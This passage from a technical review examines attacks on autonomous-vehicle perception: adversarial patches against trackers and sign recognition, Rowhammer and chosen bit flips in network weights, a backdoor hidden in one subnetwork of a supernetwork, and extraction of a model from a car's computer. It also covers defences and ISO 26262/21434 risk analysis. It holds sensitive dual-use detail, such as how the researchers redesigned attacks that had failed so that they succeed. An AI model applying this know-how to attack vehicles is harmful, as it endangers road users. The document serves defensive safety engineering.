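However, the tracker can amplify errors in an object's position. It estimates each object's speed, predicts where the object will be in the next image, and corrects the prediction with the new detection. Jia and colleagues exploit this with an attack called tracker hijacking. Their pattern suppresses the detector's box around a car and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same car and calculates a false sideways speed. After the attack stops, the tracker can continue the false track for R images, and it needs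 H new detections of the real car before following it again. With the recommended values of R and H, a parked car could seem to cut in for two seconds, or a car ahead could vanish for 0.2 seconds. On 20 video clips, attacking three consecutive images succeeded nearly every time, whereas attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time.

Later studies confirmed the effect in closed-loop tests, where the car's response determines what its sensors record next. *ControlLoc* (2024) tested a hijacking attack physically, then fed the measured effects into Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Making a vehicle seem to move into the lane had the intended effect in 91.3% of runs, and making one seem to move out did so in 71.3%. Neither effect occurred without the attack. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker is a nearby car that shares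 sensor data with the victim. Position errors of at most half a metre were enough to make the simulated victim brake on a clear road or keep driving towards a stopped vehicle.

### Stop signs in closed-loop tests

*SoK* noted in 2022 that nobody had tested the published stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system. In its own simulation, an attack worked well at close range, but by then the car was already tracking the sign and kept its decision to stop.

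A group led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine, investigated this more systematically in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023). They printed stop signs from three published attacks and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance and applied those rates in a simulator. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It approached the sign at 40, 48 and 56 km/h, ten times per setting.

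The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of images, but the car never crossed the stop line under any attack. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign from the YOLOv3 detector in most images taken from more than 20 metres away, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of images taken from between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was tracking the sign before it had to brake.

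The attacks failed partly because their designers had treated all apparent sign sizes as equally common. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car at constant speed, the number of images that show the sign at about size s is proportional to 1/s², so small sizes are the most common. Wang and colleagues redesigned two of the attacks to give small sizes correspondingly more weight and to ignore distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

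| Attack and detector | Images with sign hidden, original → redesigned | Same, at distances that matter for braking | Runs past the stop line, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 40 km/h |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 40 km/h, 100% at 48 km/h |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 40 km/h (after a further adjustment), 80% at 48 km/h, 100% at 56 km/h |

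The overall hiding rate rose by only about 17 to 21 percentage points, while the average rate of stop-line violations rose from zero to about 70%. A model-level score is a poor measure of the danger unless it also shows at what distances the attack works.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. With Apollo's tracker settings, the original attack on YOLOv5 at 56 km/h never succeeded when the car braked at 6 m/s², but it succeeded in 20% of runs at 3.4 m/s². With settings from Autoware, another driving system, it succeeded in 50% of runs at 3.4 m/s². The stopping distance (v²/2a) is about 20 metres at 6 m/s² and 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². The attack hid the sign in 11.8% of images at 20 to 25 metres, but in all images at 35 to 40 metres. A braking limit like the one ENSEMBLE chose to make phantom braking less dangerous can therefore help an attacker who hides signs.

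The zero rate for the original attacks does not hold for pedestrians. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer. On average, the original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs and their redesigned version in 82%.

### Four commercial cars

These simulations used publicly available detectors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the same group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later tested attacks on cars already on sale. They used four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, without revealing which car gave which result. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to attack. The researchers tried three published hiding attacks on each function, optimising each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN as surrogates for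 the unknown commercial detector. They drove each of the 30 resulting combinations three times at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car.

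Both successful combinations targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The average of 6.67% therefore understates the risk for owners of that model. An attacker could buy or rent the same car, try six printed signs and keep one that works. One of the two successful combinations used RP2, which had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%.

Three runs are also too few to distinguish an attack that always works from one that usually does. The researchers judged success by whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not by whether the car braked. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this estimate assumes that all models from a brand behave alike and counts five brands, although they tested four cars.

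### Remembered signs

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds and cleared a stop sign from the display only once they had passed its position. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

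With such a memory, one clear detection is enough to store a sign. To hide a sign, the attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake one, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If pᵢ is the chance of success at moment i and the n moments are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

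Suppose a car approaches a sign over 30 metres at 54 km/h, which takes two seconds, and can store a sign after a tenth of a second. It then has 20 chances to store one. An attack that hides the sign must work every time, so if it works with 90% probability each time, it succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that fakes a sign has to work only once, so even with 10% probability each time, it succeeds overall with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

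In practice, the moments are correlated because the print, the sunlight and the network stay the same throughout the approach. If the 20 moments fell into four groups of five that always succeeded or failed together, hiding would succeed 66% of the time and faking 34%. With perfect correlation, the rates would return to 90% and 10%. Positive correlation therefore makes hiding easier and faking harder than the formulas suggest. In the commercial tests, each of the 30 combinations either succeeded in every run or failed in every run, which suggests strong correlation, though three runs are weak evidence. Whatever the correlation, hiding can never succeed more often than it does at its hardest moment, so an attack that is weak in one distance range will usually fail.

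When Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to white-box attacks, the success rate for hiding fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for the RP2 attack and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. SIB's faking attack reached 87.6%. These figures are averages over several speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, because the researchers know only that one second is enough for the commercial cars. If a car needed the full second, the two-second approach would contain two moments instead of 20, and the hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each moment would succeed 81% of the time.

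Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it withstood every attack, while the car that two attacks defeated had it. The low test speed also favoured the cars that remember signs, since at 8 km/h they had about six times as long to detect the sign as they would at 48 km/h. The tests on the cars included only hiding attacks, so they do not show how easily a false sign would enter the memory.

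Faking a sign can be difficult when a system requires more than a single detection. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a disguised stop-sign pattern on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. A single pedestrian made the detector more likely to report a stop sign but did not stop the car in any of ten runs. Two stationary pedestrians, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop it. When the pair walked alongside the car and stayed in view, the car stopped in up to 50% of runs. The same pattern on a signpost had stopped the car, so size and time in view both mattered. *RACF* (2026) also relates the outcome of stop-sign attacks to their duration relative to the system's reaction time, and counts late braking as a failure.

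### Emergency braking and the driver

Once a false distance or lane position reaches the planner, emergency braking and the driver are the remaining protection. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated both with OpenPilot. They altered the perception model's output by amounts taken from earlier attacks instead of displaying patches, so their results apply to attacks that have already deceived the model. Without safeguards, all 360 attacked runs ended in an accident. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 unattacked runs, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly.

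Emergency braking in the simulation depended on the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 80 km/h, 20 metres behind one at 48 km/h, has a time to collision of about 2.2 seconds, which is short enough to trigger full braking. At that range, the simulated attack added 38 metres to the measured distance, which raises the calculated time to 6.5 seconds. The system then does not brake, because its first braking stage starts when the time to collision falls to 5.9 seconds.

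For attacks on distance, emergency braking that used the same corrupted data prevented 19.17% of accidents, while braking based on an independent sensor prevented all of them. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 40%. For steering attacks, emergency braking with independent data prevented 40.83% of accidents, and the driver prevented 48.33%.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When an attack corrupted both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and a check on the commands reduced that share to between 50% and 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the priority of emergency braking, which overrode the driver even when the car needed steering.

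An attacker can also defeat these safeguards through timing. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that alters camera images when false acceleration would be most dangerous. It succeeded in 82.6% of cases even with emergency braking and a simulated driver active, whereas these safeguards stopped every attack that used random or standard perturbations. The attacker needs access to the live camera images, for example through malicious software, and getting it is much harder than printing a sign.

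### Systems with fewer filters

Trackers' protection against missed objects does not extend to every driving function. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used small model cars in which a network's output goes almost directly to the steering. Lane markings projected onto the floor caused large steering errors. The cars drove at 1 to 2 m/s with a single camera, so the size of the errors is weak evidence of how a production car would behave.

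End-to-end planners have no separate list of tracked objects. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports attacks on such planners using NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. A single patch designed to work in many scenes gave a collision rate of 13.6%, compared with 38.4% for attacks that changed the pixels of each image separately. Not all of these collisions are due to the attack, since even without a patch, one planner had a collision rate of 16.7% on one of the drives. Across all drives, the patch raised that planner's rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%.

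Conventional planners also differ. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners with perfect information about surrounding objects and no attacker. One completed 89.7% of the test events successfully and the other 56.8%. A system-level rate measured with one planner may therefore not hold for another, even if both use the same detector.

### How much protection the filtering gives

Published success rates clearly overstate the danger from patterns that hide a traffic sign when the attacker optimised them on a model other than the target. Both the closed-loop simulations and the commercial tests support this. The evidence does not extend to attacks that fake signs, hide pedestrians or shift tracked objects, some of which have high system-level success rates.

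Carmakers also cannot rely on the low rates for hidden signs. Under ISO 26262, engineers specify a safety mechanism for a particular fault and test that it works. The commercial study gives no indication that manufacturers designed sign memory as a defence. The memory may exist only to show the right sign on the dashboard at the right place. A software update could shorten it, or a smoother braking setting could make the car decide to stop from farther away, at a distance where the attack works. Testing the detector alone would not reveal either change. Attackers can also adapt, as Wang and colleagues did in 2023 when they redesigned attacks that had never made the simulated car miss a stop.

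A carmaker could turn sign memory into a safety mechanism by specifying how long it lasts and which detections may enter it, then testing it against both hidden and false signs. False signs need particular attention because a longer memory helps the car retain a genuine stop sign that becomes hidden, but also makes it retain a fake one for longer.

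## Attacks on the stored model and the chip that runs it

An attacker can deceive a perception model through its inputs or alter the model itself, either during training or later in the memory of the car's computer. Tracking helps less against changes to the model, because a corrupted weight affects every image until the computer reloads the model.

### The effect of one flipped bit

A network's weights are stored in memory as bits, and a bit-flip attack changes individual bits. The damage depends on the number format and the bit's position.

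The 32-bit floating-point format has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction m. Together they stand for

value = ± (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127).

In 32-bit floating point, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, with an exponent field of 122, or 01111010 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips to 1, the field becomes 250 and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which makes any sum that includes it useless. A flip in the last fraction bit would change the weight by less than one part in ten million.

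A quantised network stores its weights as small integers, mainly to save memory, time and energy. With a scale factor of 0.001, the 8-bit integer 50 represents a weight of 0.05. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer counts as −128, so flipping it turns 50 into −78 and the weight into −0.078. The new weight has the wrong sign, but it is no larger than many others in the layer, and a network with millions of weights can usually tolerate the error.

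Most bit flips are harmless, though estimates of the share of vulnerable bits differ. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) puts it below 0.01%. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites simulations in which almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit. In a 32-bit model, those bits would make up more than 1% of the total. The number format may explain much of the difference.

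An attacker who knows the weights can search for the vulnerable bits. The search uses the gradient to estimate how much flipping each bit would increase the loss, flips the bit with the largest estimated increase, and repeats the calculation on the damaged network. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced a quantised image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

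### What the hardware metrics measure

ISO 26262 sets three numerical targets for random hardware faults. They are defined in terms of failure rates λ, which engineers usually give in FIT (failures per billion hours).

The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can violate a safety goal on their own, either because no safety mechanism covers them or because they slip past the one that does:

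single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of such faults) / (rate of all safety-related faults).

The latent fault metric covers hidden faults that become dangerous only together with a second fault. For example, a broken error-correction circuit does no harm until a memory cell fails. The metric is 1 minus the share of latent faults among all faults that are not single-point faults. The third target limits the overall rate at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

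For ASIL D, the single-point fault metric must be at least 99%, the latent fault metric at least 90%, and the overall rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT. If the hardware behind a braking function has a total fault rate of 500 FIT, faults that can directly violate the safety goal may account for at most 5 FIT, and latent faults for at most 49.5 of the remaining 495 FIT. Hardware with a total of 2,000 FIT could meet the 99% target with 20 FIT of dangerous faults and still exceed the 10 FIT limit.

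These calculations weight each fault by how often it occurs by chance. In a one-gigabyte memory, the probability that a second random bit flip hits the same 16-byte word as the first is about one in 67 million, so engineers can treat double errors from independent flips as very rare. ISO 26262 also requires an analysis of faults with a common cause, such as a shared power supply, but these causes are accidental. An attacker chooses which bits to flip, can flip several in the same word, and can repeat the attack in every car with the same weakness. Failure rates don't account for deliberate faults, so a chip can meet all three ASIL D targets and still be vulnerable.

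*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) compares chosen and random bit flips in OpenPilot's driving network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues flipped two bits of the network's 32-bit weights in software and ran 400 simulations in which a car approached another at 56 km/h. To choose the bits, they ranked the weights by (gradient × weight)², kept the top 100, and searched these for the flips that pushed the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction. They triggered the flips at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was already close to a slower one.

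The chosen bit flips made the car follow too closely in 42.25% of runs and leave its lane in 76%. With two random flips, the rates were 0.5% and 1%, almost the same as with no fault (0% and 1%). The chosen flips still produced rates of 31% and 68% when triggered at random moments, so timing mattered less than the choice of bits.

This comparison probably exaggerates how harmless random faults are, because the random flips affected only sign bits. Two flips at random bit positions in 32-bit weights would hit at least one top exponent bit in about 6% of cases.

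### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

Computers keep large models in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and each access to a row slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. The memory refreshes the charge in all its cells many times a second, but in a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so often between two refreshes that bits flip in a nearby row, which may hold another program's data.

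Lin and colleagues carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which many neural networks run. They attacked NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They used small differences in access time to work out which addresses lay in the same part of the memory, then ran many threads in parallel to access the rows fast enough. The memory has a built-in protection that tracks up to 16 heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, so they overloaded it with decoy rows. They found eight bit flips across the four memory banks they attacked.

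They used these flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. In each of up to 50 attempts, they shifted the victim's model in memory so that the weak cell held part of a different weight. The most damaging flip of the top exponent bit reduced accuracy from an average of 71.3% to 0.08%, and eight attempts were enough to cause a relative loss of more than 99%. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect. The attack on 32-bit models failed because none of the flips fell on their top exponent bit, but the researchers expect a longer search would find one that does.

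In this study, the attacker runs a program on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen in a cloud data centre, and error correction is switched off. In a car, an attacker would first have to get software onto the driving computer, which would be easier if entertainment apps shared its chip and memory.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits along with the data. The common type corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. Three or more can look like a different single error, which the circuit then corrects wrongly. ECC stopped the 2025 attack, but Lin, Qu and colleagues developed a stronger one in *GPUThor* (2026). It accesses the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys. On four workstation GPUs with ECC off, they found 387 words with two flipped bits and two with three. They found no flips on the newer GPUs they tested or on GPUs with other types of memory.

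With ECC switched on, the attacks caused an average of one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each error made the GPU unusable until a reset. Shutting down is a sensible response to a rare random fault, but it also lets an attacker switch off the car's perception. Programs could still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detected the error.

### The weak point of quantised networks

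Each output channel of a neural network layer has a bias, a constant that the network adds to every result in that channel. Even in a quantised network, developers usually store biases as 32-bit integers, because they take up little space. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) tested six image and speech networks and found that the squared change in the output was 65 to 12,000 times as large after a random bit flip in a typical bias as after a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights.

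The large effect comes from the scale of the bias, which is the weight scale multiplied by the input scale. With scales of 0.001 and 0.02, one step of the bias is worth 0.00002. If the layer's 8-bit outputs also have a scale of 0.02, they span 5.1. A flip in bit 18 of the bias shifts the result by 2¹⁸ × 0.00002, or about 5.2, more than the whole range. A flip in any of the top 14 bits can therefore fix the channel at its highest or lowest value for every image.

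Abumandour and colleagues built on this with CoarseHammer, an attack that requires no knowledge of the weights and no test images. The attacker must know the network's architecture, which shows where the biases lie in memory, but can use a flip in any of their bits. When the researchers could place flips freely, the attack reduced each of ten models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs, and the typical successful run needed no more than 24 flips. It also worked while the victim kept retraining the model, because retraining changes the values of the biases but not their location. A carmaker therefore could not stop such an attack just by sending out new weights.

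The same concentration could help the defender. In the six networks, the 8-bit weights made up 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored bits. Storing two extra copies of the remaining bits and taking a majority vote would enlarge the model by less than 20%, and by less than 1% in the best case. An attacker would then have to find the few vulnerable bits among the 8-bit weights, which requires far more information.

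None of these experiments flipped bits on an automotive chip. Abumandour and colleagues attacked the memory of an Intel PC, the GPU attacks used workstation hardware, and Zhao and colleagues injected faults in a simulation. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) comes closest to testing an embedded system. It reports an average of 1,024 bit flips on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, in runs of more than 20 hours. The affected rows lay at very regular intervals, so the result needs independent confirmation.

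Cars may be vulnerable even though automotive tests are lacking. Driving computers often use LPDDR, a low-power type of DRAM. According to measurements cited in the GPUHammer study, bits in one generation of LPDDR flipped after about 4,800 accesses to a row, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000 GPU.

### A backdoor in one subnetwork

An attacker who can influence training can plant a backdoor without access to the chip. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *BadNets* (2017), an early example, added a bright pixel to the corner of some training images of handwritten digits and gave those images wrong labels. A network trained on them misreads digits that have the pixel. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger.

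In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in a supernetwork, a model containing many subnetworks of different sizes that share one set of weights. The design suits computers with limited computing resources because they can switch between subnetworks immediately, without using memory to keep a separate model for each situation or taking time to load one. In the researchers' example, a car driving slowly in a storm has time to run a large, accurate model, but at high speed in clear weather it needs a faster one. One of the supernetworks in the study had subnetworks that need between 123 and 445 million operations per image.

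A supernetwork can contain up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks and often takes more than a thousand GPU hours to train. Developers therefore often share pretrained supernetworks, and an attacker could supply one that contains a backdoor. A malicious employee or malware on the training servers could also plant the backdoor.

Ordinary poisoning spreads to all subnetworks through the shared weights, so a tester could find the backdoor in any of them. VillainNet confines it by minimising

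δ(s, t) · L(s, correct answer) + p · L(t, attacker's answer).

Here t is the target subnetwork, s is another subnetwork picked at random during training, and L is the loss on images with the trigger. The distance δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much s and t differ, for instance in the number of operations. The number p sets the balance between the two terms. The target learns to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, while other subnetworks learn to ignore the trigger. This second effect is strongest for the subnetworks that differ most from the target. An attacker who knows how the car selects subnetworks can target the ones it uses in storms.

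The trigger worked about 99% of the time in the target subnetwork, on images of both traffic signs and everyday objects. In an experiment on traffic signs, the other sampled subnetworks responded to the trigger hardly more often than by chance, and accuracy on normal signs stayed at around 96%. The tests used image datasets and were not run in a vehicle.

A tester had to check 66 randomly chosen subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If a share φ of the subnetworks shows the backdoor, a random search takes 1/φ attempts on average, so these figures correspond to shares of 1.5% and 0.4%. A 95% chance of finding the backdoor requires about three times as many attempts, or roughly 200 and 750. The search also succeeds only if the check recognises the backdoor when it reaches an affected subnetwork.

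The researchers, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, describe checking on this scale as infeasible. That seems too pessimistic for a carmaker, which could approve perhaps ten subnetworks, test each one and block the rest. The car would adapt less finely to its surroundings, but testers would no longer have to search at random.

Bit flips can also plant a backdoor in a model that was clean when the car left the factory. Yan and colleagues describe an attack that selects influential neurons in the last layer, computes a trigger that activates them, and then flips bits so that the trigger produces the attacker's chosen output.

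### Copying the model from the car

Exact bit searches and gradient-based patterns work best with the real weights, and anyone who owns the car has physical access to its computer. Secure boot is supposed to keep such people out by checking the manufacturer's digital signature when the computer starts and running only software that passes. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly disturbs the processor's power supply during start-up so that the processor makes an error and skips a check.

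In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented a voltage-glitching attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. It gave them full control of the system and let them extract code and data. Unlike the bit-flip experiments, this attack targeted the driving computer of a production car. It required specialist skills and direct access to the electronics, but a thief needs to extract a model only once, because cars with the same hardware and software version usually run the same model.

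A stolen model makes white-box attacks possible. Patterns optimised on it would probably succeed more often than the transferred patterns that mostly failed in Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars, though sign memory and tracking would still hinder them. The thief could also test thousands of patterns offline before printing one. An attack like CoarseHammer needs only the model's architecture, which researchers have recovered from compiled program files and from the timing of a running model.

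### Protecting the weights

The reported costs of the main defences vary widely, and they come from different models and hardware:

| Measure | Reported cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| ECC on GPU memory | 6.5% of memory, 3% to 10% slower | Tests on the A6000, with the memory figure from earlier work (Lin and colleagues) |
| Small network that checks the main one (DeepDyve) | 9.1% more computation | Small test images (Yan and colleagues) |
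| Decoy neurons with checksums (NeuroPots) | 9.7% more time, about 1.4% less accuracy | Small test images (Yan and colleagues) |
| Running every computation twice | 100% more computation | General estimate (Rahaman and colleagues) |
| Built-in performance monitors (BARE-AI) | Under 3% energy, under 4% chip area, about 10% more delay | Chip design that has not been built (Rahaman and colleagues) |

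ECC is worth including in a safety-related system because it handles ordinary random flips and forces an attacker to flip several bits in one word. Zhao and colleagues studied double flips because ECC cannot correct two errors in the same word. But ECC still detects those errors, and it corrects both if they are in different words, so working ECC would probably have stopped many of the faults they studied.

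A weight checksum is a short number that the computer calculates from a group of weights and compares with a stored value. It can reveal a change that ECC has missed. An attacker could defeat a simple sum by making two changes that cancel out, so the calculation should use a secret key. The computer also needs an intact copy of the weights to reload if the values don't match.

The check and any correction have to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262 defines as the time between a fault and the hazardous event it can cause if no safety mechanism acts. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, bit flips that steered the car to the right caused a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average. If the computer checked the whole model once a second, it might have only 0.3 seconds left to reload the weights and correct the steering. Checking a 100-megabyte model ten times a second would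 leave more time but would require reading an extra gigabyte of data every second from memory that the perception software also needs. Checking the biases often and the 8-bit weights less often would reduce the amount of data read.

Secure boot prevents an attacker from replacing the stored model if the signature covers the weights as well as the program. It does not detect bits that flip after the computer has started. It also does not protect against a backdoor planted during training, because the carmaker itself will sign the poisoned model.

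In lockstep, two processor cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. This catches a random fault in one core. But if both cores read the same corrupted weight, they produce the same wrong result and the circuit detects no mismatch. Giving each core its own copy of the weights would solve this problem, but it would double the memory the weights take up, and lockstep already doubles the computation.

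Built-in performance monitors detect the effects of a bit flip rather than the flip itself. In the BARE-AI design, counters on the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of outputs that are zero, and a small classifier labels them normal or abnormal. Rahaman and colleagues report up to 98% detection accuracy on vision models. The design can also identify the affected layer and pull abnormal weights back towards typical values. A carmaker would have to include these counters when the chip is designed, so they cannot protect cars already on the road.

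False alarms could limit the use of such monitors. At 30 images a second, one false alarm per thousand images would mean 108 an hour, which is far too many if each one makes the car brake or hand control to the driver. Requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts would reduce unnecessary reactions but delay the response to a real attack.

Detecting an attack does not restore the car's perception. When Abumandour and colleagues tested their attack against DeepDyve, the checking network flagged more than 96% of inputs but could not recover the correct outputs. A car that detects a corrupted model therefore still needs another way to see the road while it reloads the weights.

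## Analysing hazards and threats together

A doctored sign, a flipped bit or a hidden backdoor can make a car accelerate or brake at the wrong moment. Carmakers cannot defend equally against every such attack. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which ranks attacks by the harm they could cause and how easily someone could carry them out. The TARA is the security counterpart of the HARA, the hazard analysis in ISO 26262.

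### The steps of a TARA

Engineers first list the system's assets, meaning anything of value that an attacker could compromise, and the property of each that needs protection. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives the example of messages to the brakes, whose integrity matters because a false message could cause full braking. A damage scenario describes the resulting harm to road users, in this case a collision. A threat scenario describes how that harm could occur, here through forged messages to the brake controller. An attack path lists the steps, such as breaking into the entertainment system over the internet and sending the forged messages from there.

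Engineers rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories, which are safety, financial, operational and privacy. They rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains that when several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the highest feasibility counts, because an attacker can choose the easiest path. A matrix then converts impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives risk values of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, and a major impact gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Finally, engineers decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

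The standard leaves the method for rating feasibility open and offers three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list as follows:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
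| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A simpler method rates feasibility only by how close the attacker must get. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent position medium, one with local access low, and one with physical access very low. The remaining method uses a formula from general IT security. Breier and Hou show that it also rates every path requiring physical access as very low.

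### What the two analyses exchange

The HARA and the TARA both assess harm. ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to derive the safety impact from the severity classes in ISO 26262, so S3 in the HARA becomes a severe impact in the TARA. The TARA also adds causes to the safety analysis. When an attack path leads to a known hazard, safety engineers can list it as a possible cause alongside random faults and software bugs, and check whether their existing mechanisms would catch it.

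*SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which experts compare the hazardous events in the HARA with the damage scenarios in the TARA. A hazardous event without a matching damage scenario suggests that the security team has missed a target. A safety-related damage scenario without a matching hazardous event suggests a gap in the HARA.

### A false speed-limit sign in both analyses

For example, a car might read speed-limit signs and adapt its speed automatically, while the driver remains responsible. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, someone puts up a copy of an 80 km/h sign, and the car speeds up. A pedestrian then steps out 35 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.55 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a driver travelling at 50 km/h stops after about 34 metres. At 80 km/h, the car covers more than 34 metres before the brakes come on, and it hits the pedestrian at about 79 km/h.

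The following ratings are plausible for this case, but a real project might choose others:

| Rating | Value | Reason | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA: severity | S3 | A collision at this speed is likely to kill | Little |
| HARA: exposure | E4 | Town driving takes up over 10% of driving time | E3 if only streets with many pedestrians count |
| HARA: controllability | C2 | Gentle acceleration from 50 to 80 km/h takes over five seconds, so most drivers can intervene | C1 with a clear warning, C3 if the driver believes the sign |
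| HARA: result | ASIL C | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL A to D, depending on the two ratings above |
| TARA: safety impact | Severe | Follows from S3 | Little |
| TARA: financial impact | Major | Damage and liability | Moderate if insurance pays |
| TARA: operational impact | Moderate | The driver can no longer rely on speed adaptation | Major if the crash disables the car |
| TARA: privacy impact | Negligible | The attack reveals no personal data | None |
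| TARA: feasibility | High | 2 points | Depends on the method |
| TARA: risk value | 5 | Severe impact, high feasibility | 2 to 5, depending on the method |

The copied sign scores one point for up to a week of preparation and one for an easy window of opportunity, because the roadside is public but somebody may notice. A stricter analyst might rate the window moderate, but the total would be only 5 and the feasibility still high.

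The choice of method matters much more. Engineers who rate feasibility only by how close the attacker must get could class the attack as physical, because the attacker has to stand at the roadside. This gives very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. They could also class it as adjacent, because the attacker never touches the car. The feasibility is then medium and the risk value 4.

Practical experience supports the high rating. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, describe an attack that used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, which led a Tesla to read it as 85 mph. They rate the impact of altered markings and signs as medium to high, but the risk of a cascade as low because each alteration affects only passing cars.

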